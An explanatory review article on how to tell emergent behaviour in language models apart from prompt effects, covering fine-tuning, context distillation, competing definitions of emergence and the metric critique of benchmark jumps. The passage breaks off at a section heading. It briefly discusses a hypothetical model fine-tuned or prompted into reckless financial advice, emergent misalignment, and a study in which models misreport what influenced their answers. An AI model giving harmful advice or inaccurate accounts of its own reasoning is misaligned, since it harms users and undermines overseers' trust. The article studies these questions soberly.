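# Measurable signatures of emergent behaviour in large neural networks, and how they differ from prompt effects

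## How weights and prompts each shape what a model does

Most researchers broadly agree that a behaviour of a large neural network is emergent if it appears as the network grows or trains, without anyone having built it in, though narrower definitions conflict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews claims of such behaviours, from arithmetic to deception. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which do nothing until someone gives them text, and that text can itself produce the behaviour. If a model gives deceptive answers in a test, the cause may be what training did to the network, or it may be test instructions that describe a role calling for deception.

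Researchers look for measurable patterns that count as evidence of emergence, called signatures, and they have to rule out prompt effects. A prompt effect is a change in behaviour caused by a change in the text the model receives, while the network stays the same.

### From text to the next token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example "Mary had a little", after which "lamb" is very likely. The network first computes a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for each candidate token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

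$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there were only three candidates, "lamb", "dog" and "problem", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

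$$p_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid C, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training and that stay fixed while it answers. $C$ is the context, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight), the user's messages, any documents, and the output the model has produced so far. Both $\theta$ and $C$ can affect the answer $Y$, but someone reading the answer sees only $Y$.

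Text passes through a stack of layers in the network. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position and outputs a new list. Because the weights are the same for every text, a prompt can affect the answer only by changing the activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which a layer has two main parts. The first is a set of small components called attention heads, which work in parallel. At each position, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is and brings in information from the relevant ones. The second part is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

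### When behaviour can change

The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. As CSET stresses in another explainer, programmers specify how the network learns, not how it should produce any given result, so they find out what it can do by testing it afterwards.

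Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller and more selective data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main forms: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. The adapted network uses $W + BA$ in place of a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to learn, compared with almost 17 million in $W$. Adding the adapter still counts as a change to the weights, since it acts on every text the model processes, but researchers can easily remove it to compare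 how the model responds to the same prompt with and without it.

The context is the last thing that shapes a model's behaviour, and it doesn't change the weights. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that knowledge in a prompt stays outside the network's parameters and must be supplied again for every query. Within one conversation, though, the context can greatly affect what the model does. A capable model given the text "cat → tac, dog → god, bird →" will probably continue with "drib". This is in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples or instructions in the context, without any change to the weights.

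Elicitation, a related idea, means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light training. In CSET's example, researchers discovered after training that the instruction to "think step by step" made models much better at mathematical tasks. The line between elicitation and teaching is blurry. Two examples of reversed words may teach a model a task, or may only indicate which of its existing skills the user wants.

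### Two models, one answer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on thousands of examples of reckless financial advice. The developer leaves a second copy's weights unchanged but instructs it in the system prompt to play a broker who pushes clients to gamble. When a user asks each copy where to keep three months' rent, both recommend putting all of it into a single penny stock.

A model may give harmful advice because it was fine-tuned to do so or because its prompt tells it to. Deleting the instruction makes the prompted model harmless, but the fine-tuned model has no such instruction to delete. Narrow fine-tuning of this kind can also spoil a model's answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The harmful advice has a high probability in both cases, and its text doesn't show whether it came from the weights or the prompt.

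Collecting more answers need not help, because developers can train a model on purpose to behave as if it had a prompt. In context distillation, a "teacher" model sees the prompt and a "student" does not, and training pulls the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write its own answers and, at every token, penalise the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

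$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. The quantity is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In one experiment with a system prompt for medical questions, a small Llama model scored 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. After distillation it scored 76.3% without the prompt. The distilled model outscored the prompted one, so it was not an exact copy, but its weights now produced behaviour that had previously depended on the prompt.

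There is also a mathematical reason why a single output cannot settle the matter. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that, for one input, running a transformer block with a context gives exactly the same output as running it without the context on slightly different weights. Let $A(C,x)$ be what the attention part puts out for the token $x$ when the context is there, $A(x)$ what it puts out when the context is missing, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward part. Then the change to make is

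$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, which is exactly what the missing context would have contributed. The rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers, and any single effect of a context can be reproduced exactly by a change to the weights. The required change differs for each token $x$, so a single fixed edit may not match the prompt on every question. The identity also holds for a network with random weights, so it does not explain why in-context learning works so well.

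Telling the two copies apart requires changing something and comparing the results, and the prompt is the easiest thing to change. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a precise test in *Did the Model Use That?*. The model answers once with a piece of added text, such as a user's suggestion, and four times without it. The text counts as influential if the model gives the answer the text points to when it is included, but at most once in the four runs without it. If that answer appears in three or four of those runs, the text counts as having made no difference. If it appears in two, the result is inconclusive. In the example, deleting the broker sentence should return the second copy to ordinary advice, while the first copy has no such sentence to delete.

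Asking a model what influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models prompts containing users' suggestions, then asked them what their answers had relied on. Nine models cited the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases in which it had changed the answer. The other two cited it more often, but frequently did so when it had not changed the answer.

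Removal tests can also mislead when the prompt and the weights contain the same information. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) used LoRA to train models on a set of cybersecurity documents, to control what the weights contained. They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those documents and three from documents outside the training set. The researchers took four methods for scoring how much each passage mattered and adapted them to sort the passages by source. None did better than about 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Deleting a passage does not remove what the weights hold, so a relevant passage can appear to have no effect. A removal test can show that a prompt was necessary, but if the answer stays the same without the prompt, the test does not show whether the prompt would have been enough without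 the training.

Next, one can hold the prompt still and swap the weights. Doing both gives four conditions. With invented rates of reckless advice, the result might be:

| | No broker prompt | Broker prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 45% | 80% |

The prompt effect is 69 percentage points in the original model and 35 in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning adds 44 points without the prompt and only 10 with it. The prompt's effect therefore depends on which model is tested, and an experimenter who tested only with the prompt would conclude that fine-tuning hardly matters. In real models, adding a prompt can even reduce accuracy. *When Context Returns* (2026) found this in most of its settings when researchers trained a prompt's benefits into the weights and then restored the same prompt.

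A researcher can also repeat the training run with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) or with sensible financial advice in place of the reckless kind. If only the reckless data produce the behaviour, the cause is the content of the data and not fine-tuning as such. Researchers can also change the activations, either by copying them from one run of the model into another (activation patching) or by adding a chosen direction to them (activation steering). This tests which internal state causes the answer. It does not by itself show how the network got into that state, since a prompt and a fine-tuning run might both lead there.

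### Can it, and does it tend to?

The original model gave reckless advice when given the broker prompt, so it already had the ability before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed how readily it gave such advice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes between capabilities and propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something if it tried, while its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon but refuse to do so.

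People often merge the question of whether a model can do something with the question of whether it tends to do it, but the two need different evidence. One successful prompt is strong evidence of an ability, provided that the prompt did not contain the solution and the success was not luck. Failures are much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. As CSET notes, tests can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent, because someone may yet find a better prompt. A tendency has to be measured as a rate across contexts like those in which people will use the model, so one striking transcript is very weak evidence of it.

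Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measured tendencies with multiple-choice questions easy enough that ability would not limit the answers. They gave the questions to twelve models, both with no system prompt and under seven system prompts that pushed for more or less of a trait, such as aversion to risk. In most cases the measured trait followed the prompt closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, though one small Qwen 3 model reached only 0.41 on risk. So a system prompt can usually produce what looks like a tendency. The models also answered the same questions differently with no system prompt, and those differences come from the models themselves. On a scale where the prompts ran from −3 (risk-seeking) to +3 (risk-averse), Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10.

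### How much the prompt accounts for

Even the questions that produced those default scores were prompts. Every learned behaviour needs some context to bring it out, so it is more useful to ask how much of a difference in behaviour goes with a difference in the prompt than whether the behaviour comes from the model or the prompt.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, put numbers on this. They asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each, and split up the score of every answer:

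$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

The terms are the overall average, the effect of model $m$, the effect of prompt $p$, the extra effect of combining that model with that prompt, and the remaining variation between repeated runs $r$. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar split for the usefulness of answers from nine models, each of which answered 497 prompts five times.

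| Share of variance | Model | Prompt | Model with prompt | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |
| Usefulness of answers | 7% | 44% | 24% | 25% |

The first two rows come from the same answers to the same prompts, but the prompt's share of the variation falls from 36% to 4% when the measure changes. The low figure is not surprising, since none of the ten prompts was meant to change the number of ideas, but it shows that a model's dependence on its prompt varies with what is measured. In the last column, a third of the variation in the number of ideas appears even when the model and prompt stay the same, so a single transcript can mislead.

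These shares also depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. The 497 prompts behind the usefulness row are different questions, not rewordings of one, so its 44% mostly reflects that some questions are easier to answer usefully than others. In the bottle experiment, "model" covers more than the weights, because Haase and colleagues used the commercial models through their providers' services and kept each provider's default settings. When *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) separated the question from the template around it, the template explained more of the variation in next-token logits than the question did in every model except two small versions of GPT-2. A comparison between two models with different templates is therefore partly a comparison between templates, although the template doesn't necessarily decide the answers, since logits can shift a good deal without changing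 which answer ranks first.

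## Competing definitions of emergence and the evidence each requires

Swapping prompts and weights can show what a behaviour depends on, but whether the behaviour counts as emergent depends on the definition, and researchers use several that conflict. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) identifies four in research on language models. The first is an ability that a model has without explicit training for it. The second is almost the opposite, an ability that the model learned from its pretraining data. The third is an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and the fourth adds that it must appear suddenly and unpredictably. Physics and philosophy have older definitions, and some critics want AI researchers to return to them.

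### New properties in larger systems

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct everything else from them. Molecules are the simplest example. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. Quantum mechanics favours neither the pyramid nor its mirror image, and the molecule flips between the two about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Nobody had by then seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate, and the sugar molecules that living things make, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The larger molecules have a fixed orientation that the laws do not specify, and there is no single size at which it begins.

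Anderson claimed that a "simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles" would fail, but he proposed no measurement. The closest thing to a refutation would be to predict the new property from the laws of the parts before anyone had seen it. Explaining the property later doesn't count against emergence. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it, and it is still Anderson's most spectacular case.

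In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a gold atom lacks. This definition doesn't require even a failed prediction. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for this kind of emergence. The test is easy to apply, but almost everything passes it. For example, any network that can add two numbers has an emergent property, because no single weight can add them.

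### Deducing a behaviour or having to run it

Philosophers distinguish strong from weak emergence. Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if one cannot deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. This rules out everything a language model writes. Given the weights, the context and the random draws, anyone with enough time could work out each token by arithmetic, so no test score could be evidence of strong emergence. (The argument covers behaviour only, and leaves open whether a network could have experiences.)

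Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. Evidence that a network's behaviour was unexpected would be forecasts recorded before the test. But two observers with different expectations can disagree about whether the same network's behaviour is emergent and both be right.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence without relying on anyone's surprise. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rule and external conditions, but only by simulation. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. It is easy to see from this rule that a two-by-two block of living cells will never change. But a five-cell pattern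 called the R pentomino throws off debris for 1,103 steps before settling into an area of 51 by 109 cells, and as far as anyone knew, one could only find this out by running it.

In a language model, the small-scale rule is the arithmetic of the layers, and the context is an external condition, like the starting pattern in the Game of Life. A behaviour that appears only after a certain prompt can therefore still be weakly emergent. Refuting a claim of weak emergence requires a shortcut that derives the behaviour from the weights and the context without running the network. Confirming the claim is much harder, since a failed search for a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson that this definition describes the limits of our knowledge rather than the system. Bedau holds that even a calculator with unlimited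 power would have to simulate the system to derive its behaviour.

Statistical regularities don't count against weak emergence either. One can run thousands of random Life patterns, record how often they produce a certain shape, and state that frequency as a law without being able to derive it. Likewise, a smooth curve of test scores across models comes from running the models, so it isn't evidence against weak emergence.

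### Abilities that only larger models have

Most AI researchers use a definition that Wei and colleagues published in 2022. As Berti and colleagues report it, an ability is emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Anderson's extrapolation started from a few particles, whereas this one starts from models that already have millions or billions of weights. An ability that even the smallest model has therefore does not count as emergent, even if no one can explain its origin. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) imagines that people had only ever built large models, and points out that none of those models' abilities would then qualify.

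To test the claim of emergence, a researcher needs a series of models, a task, a metric and a forecast. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes the models, the distribution of test questions and the metric in its definition, and lists prompt controls among the checks to run before accepting a claim. The claim is refuted if a smaller model can do the task or if the forecast is correct.

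Rogers and Luccioni doubt that the usual evidence for emergence is good enough. They argue that common model sizes have been so far apart that results from intermediate sizes would probably have formed a smooth curve. If the training data resembles the test, a larger model should do better anyway, because it has more capacity to learn that data. They also cite smaller models that matched supposedly emergent performance, though with a lot of extra help. Right-or-wrong scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden.

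Du and colleagues propose repairing the definition by replacing model size with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. An ability is then emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Havlík still finds such definitions too superficial because they describe curves and leave out what happens inside the network.

Neither version specifies what the prompt should contain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the size-based definition to few-shot prompting, in which a few worked examples come before the question. If every model gets the same examples, a change in the prompt cannot explain the jump in performance between model sizes. The larger model may still need the examples to do the task.

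### Abilities that nobody trained for

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that developers do not explicitly specify a model's emergent abilities, since they train it only to predict the next word. Rogers and Luccioni say "not trained for" could mean either that the model saw no training data for the ability, or that it did and the developers were unaware of it. The second condition is easy to meet, and we learn little about the network when an ability meets it. For example, ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible chess moves would count as emergent if its developers had forgotten how many chess games are on the web.

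The first reading is much harder to satisfy. It requires searching the training data for anything that could have taught the ability, and companies often keep that data secret. Even for open models, Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for tracing an output to the amount and kind of evidence behind it. Newly written test questions don't solve the problem, because they can closely resemble old ones. In three popular question-answering datasets, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training portion. Rogers and Luccioni concluded in 2023 that no evidence existed for emergence in this sense. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem cannot have copied the solution, but it may have learned every technique it used from its training data.

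### A simpler description inside the network

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that surprise, sudden jumps and the absence of explicit training all miss the point. They require a coarse-grained description, meaning a few variables that predict the system without its microscopic details. Fluid dynamics predicts how water flows from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without the position of any molecule. In a network, the variables must describe something inside it and "screen off" the individual weights and activations. If $Z$ stands for the coarse-grained variables, $M$ for the microscopic details and $Y$ for the behaviour, a standard way to write this is

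$$P(Y \mid Z, M) = P(Y \mid Z)$$

Once $Z$ is known, $M$ adds nothing to the prediction.

This nearly reverses Bedau's test. Krakauer and colleagues look for a simple internal mechanism that predicts a model's answers, but if someone can derive the answers from that mechanism without running the network, the answers are no longer weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The two definitions are compatible only when the simple description comes from observation and nobody can derive it from the small-scale rule.

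Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence and expect at least some of them to hold. *Scaling* means that adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description. *Criticality* means that the organisation changes abruptly as some control variable changes, as water's does with temperature. They see little resemblance between this and jumps in test scores, because temperature is one quantity while "scale" covers billions of interdependent weights, a vast body of text, or both. They also don't accept double descent as evidence of criticality. In double descent, a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, but ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive, because the peak in a convolutional network's error coincided with a qualitative change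 in the statistics of its learned features.

*Compression* means that the network forms a compressed representation and uses it. Krakauer and colleagues' candidate is a model trained on Othello moves that developed an internal representation of the board, though they call the evidence that it used this representation weak. *Novel bases* are a small set of internal elements from which the network can build many patterns. The last condition, *generalization*, means that abilities from one task help with others. It is the only condition an observer can test without examining the network's internals. A model that met only this condition would still lack the coarse-grained variables that Krakauer and colleagues set as the minimum, so the five conditions work better as kinds of evidence than as alternative definitions.

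Berti and colleagues turn this requirement into three checks: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the weights add nothing to predicting the behaviour once the circuit is known. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way.

### Whether behaviour can be enough

Complex output alone doesn't establish emergence in a language model, so we also need to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In knowledge-out systems, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex structure, as silicon and oxygen atoms do in a quartz crystal. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a model's weights individually to fit a huge amount of text, so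 complex output may only reflect complex input. In the extreme case, the network has an internal counterpart for every detail of its data, and no simpler description exists. A sudden jump in performance doesn't establish emergence either, because an ordinary computer program that isn't considered emergent can also fail until the programmer adds the last loop.

One network could do three-digit addition by storing an answer for each of the 810,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 100 to 999. Another could add column by column, which takes only 200 rules, one for each combination of two digits with or without a carry. Both would score 100%, but only the second would have a simple internal description.

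Krakauer and colleagues conclude that external behaviour is never sufficient in a trained system. This seems right for ordinary test scores, especially when the training data is secret, but it is less convincing for controlled experiments. If researchers trained both networks on a tenth of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the lookup table would fail. Patterns in the errors, such as a cluster in sums with a carry, could narrow the possibilities further. Physics gives another reason for doubt because, as Havlík points out, physicists found laws relating pressure, temperature and volume before they looked for molecular causes. Behaviour can therefore suggest a coarse-grained description and rule out some rivals. But a network that adds unseen pairs correctly might use columns and carries or many overlapping rules of thumb, and researchers would need to look inside the network and intervene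 on it to tell these apart with confidence.

An ability that fails the test may still be useful. Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent *intelligence*, which uses a few coarse-grained ideas to solve many kinds of problem. Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that much human expertise would fail the standard for intelligence. For example, chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov's objection does not affect the definition of emergent capability, but it is a good reason not to treat "not emergent" as a criticism.

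### Calling all network behaviour emergent

Havlík thinks it is a mistake to look for a special cause of emergence, because neural networks are nonlinear systems whose abilities come from the interaction of all their neurons. They are also extremely sensitive to small changes. In one study Havlík cites, changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ had the same effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh.

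Havlík argues partly against Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. Havlík replies that inputs are part of the network. At the level of neurons there are only patterns of activity, and nothing marks one pattern as an instruction and another as a worked example. Havlík concludes that no kind of input can be the sole cause of an ability, and that the behaviour is emergent whatever form the input takes.

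A prompt does nothing without weights, but an experimenter can still test its effect by deleting a sentence and comparing the answers. The experimenter wrote the prompt, so there is no need to identify the input from the neurons. Havlík's own conclusion lists types of prompting among the things on which abilities depend. The charitable reading is that the prompt affects which behaviour appears but not whether it is emergent.

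On that reading, the broker prompt and the fine-tuning both produce emergent recklessness, and the unmodified model's sensible advice is emergent too. The definition separates neural networks from conventional programs, which one can trace rule by rule, but it cannot separate one network behaviour from another, and no comparison of prompts, sizes or training runs could refute it. Rogers and Luccioni similarly object that the philosophical sense of the word fits a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative as well as it fits the latest language model. *Let's Talk About Emergence*, a forum post on the word's history, notes that systems theory would count language models of every size as emergent. Havlík does make one testable claim, that nobody can deduce a network's general abilities from a detailed account of its neurons.

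### Three hard cases

The differences are easiest to see with a calculator, a language model that can add three-digit numbers only once the model exceeds a certain size, and a model that does a task only when its prompt contains worked examples.

| What makes it emergent | Calculator | Adds only above a certain size | Needs worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole has a property its parts lack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
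| Knowing the parts does not let one predict it | No | Probably | Probably |
| Nobody could deduce it, even in principle | No | No | No |
| It is unexpected given the low-level principles | No | Depends on the observer | Depends on the observer |
| One can derive it only by simulation | No | Yes, unless a shortcut exists | Yes, unless a shortcut exists |
| Smaller models lack it, and forecasts missed it | No series of models | Yes, if the forecasts failed | Only if smaller models fail with the same examples |
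| The model learned it in pretraining | No | Yes | Partly, perhaps |
| The model had no training data for it | No training | Almost certainly not | Depends on the task |
| Developers did not know of the data for it | No training | Possibly | Possibly |
| A coarse-grained internal description predicts it | Yes, but by design | Unknown without looking inside | Unknown without looking inside |
| A complex neural network produces it | No | Yes | Yes |

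A calculator has an excellent coarse-grained description, because arithmetic predicts its display without any information about its transistors. Krakauer and colleagues still don't count it as emergent, because engineers designed it to behave that way. This adds a condition about history to a definition about structure, which makes networks hard to classify. If one developer rewards a model for correct sums and another trains only on general text, both models could end up with the same internal mechanism, even though only the first developer was aiming for arithmetic.

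In a separate note, Chalmers tries to exclude programs another way, by requiring simple mechanisms that combine in simple ways. A calculator or a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, fails this test because a programmer supplies its complicated organisation. Chalmers thought neural networks passed. This is less clear for a language model, which has a simple training rule but billions of individually adjusted weights.

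In the second case, a real one reported by Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These results fit the scale-based definition, but the largest model has more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, and accuracy could have risen gradually between those sizes. We cannot tell from the scores whether the largest model adds column by column, so they don't test the coarse-grained definition.

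In the third case, the difference the worked examples make is a prompt effect. If smaller models fail even with the examples, the ability to learn from examples is also emergent in the scale-based sense. *Let's Talk About Emergence* describes a dispute over this distinction. Bommasani and colleagues called in-context learning emergent because GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, showed it and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, did not. Lu and colleagues denied that success with examples in the prompt shows an emergent ability to do the task. These claims can both be true, because the first is about learning from examples and the second is about doing the task without them. The large model's score with examples is not enough to support either claim. The first also requires smaller models' scores on the same prompt, and the second requires the large model's score without the examples.

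## Benchmark scores across model sizes

Most early claims that abilities emerge with scale were based on plots of benchmark scores against model size. Critics soon asked whether the jumps in those plots came from the models or from how the benchmarks were scored.

### The original jumps

The best-known jump in benchmark scores is in three-digit addition. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reported that accuracy rose from about 1% to 8% and then 80% with model size in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. A model's loss on general text falls smoothly with size, but they considered this compatible with the jump because one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average loss barely moves, much as daily weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal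 average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of similar cases, many of them from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. On one BIG-Bench arithmetic task, with two worked examples in every prompt, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. The pattern was similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, which gets 25%, but DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

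The clearest case of researchers failing to predict the effect of scale is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

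The paper also reports that two co-authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which tasks' scores jumped as models grew. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks. "Modified arithmetic" counted as emergent, while "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly.

Wei and colleagues also counted a prompting technique as emergent if it helps only large models. For instance, asking for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. This is a prompt effect, but its strength depends on the model's weights, so neither the prompt nor scale alone explains it.

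### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Let $\ell$ be the loss per token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token. Suppose that the loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, following a power law with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

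$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

As the model grows, $p$ rises gradually towards 1. Exact-match accuracy, however, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has $L$ tokens and errors on them are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L = \exp\!\left[-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

An alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its average is about $L(1-p)$, which changes in direct proportion to $p$. For answers of five tokens, the two metrics give:

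| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability $p$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the average number of wrong tokens from 2.5 to 1 but raises the accuracy of whole answers more than tenfold. Because every token must be right, longer answers should require larger models. This fits the data of Wei and colleagues, who put GPT-3's threshold at 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums and at 175 billion for four- and five-digit sums.

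The formula can also be used to calculate per-token probability from accuracy. If the three-digit sums had three-token answers, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-token probabilities of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which is still a large improvement but a much less sudden one.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. If the tokens of an answer were either all correct or all wrong, accuracy would equal $p$, and exact matching would add no jump. The formula therefore shows only that scoring could have produced the published curves.

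### Tests of the metric explanation

To test whether the choice of metric caused the sudden jumps in scores, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On the longer answers, scores showed the familiar jump with model size under exact matching, but improved steadily under token edit distance. Both metrics used the same answers, so the difference can only have come from the scoring.

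A small test set can also hide early progress. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with $p = 0.3$ on five-token answers gets about 0.24% of them right. It has a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but would get about 24 right out of 10,000. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks, and exact-match accuracy rose smoothly with size.

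For BIG-Bench they mostly had to rely on published scores. They used an emergence score that the benchmark's creators had proposed. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the scores of models in order of size, it is

$$E = \pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

$E$ is positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% give $E = 4$, while 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40% give $E = 40$. $E$ measures a jump about as directly as any signature yet proposed, but the formula ignores how far apart the model sizes are, so a large gap between two sizes can raise $E$ by itself.

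At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of cases appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice grading, which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps should turn up by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (their paper says about a million).

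"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. Counting only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff made the ability seem to appear suddenly. A transformer that classified handwritten characters gave a similar result when it earned a point only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they are not direct evidence about the jumps in language models.

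### Jumps that remain under other metrics

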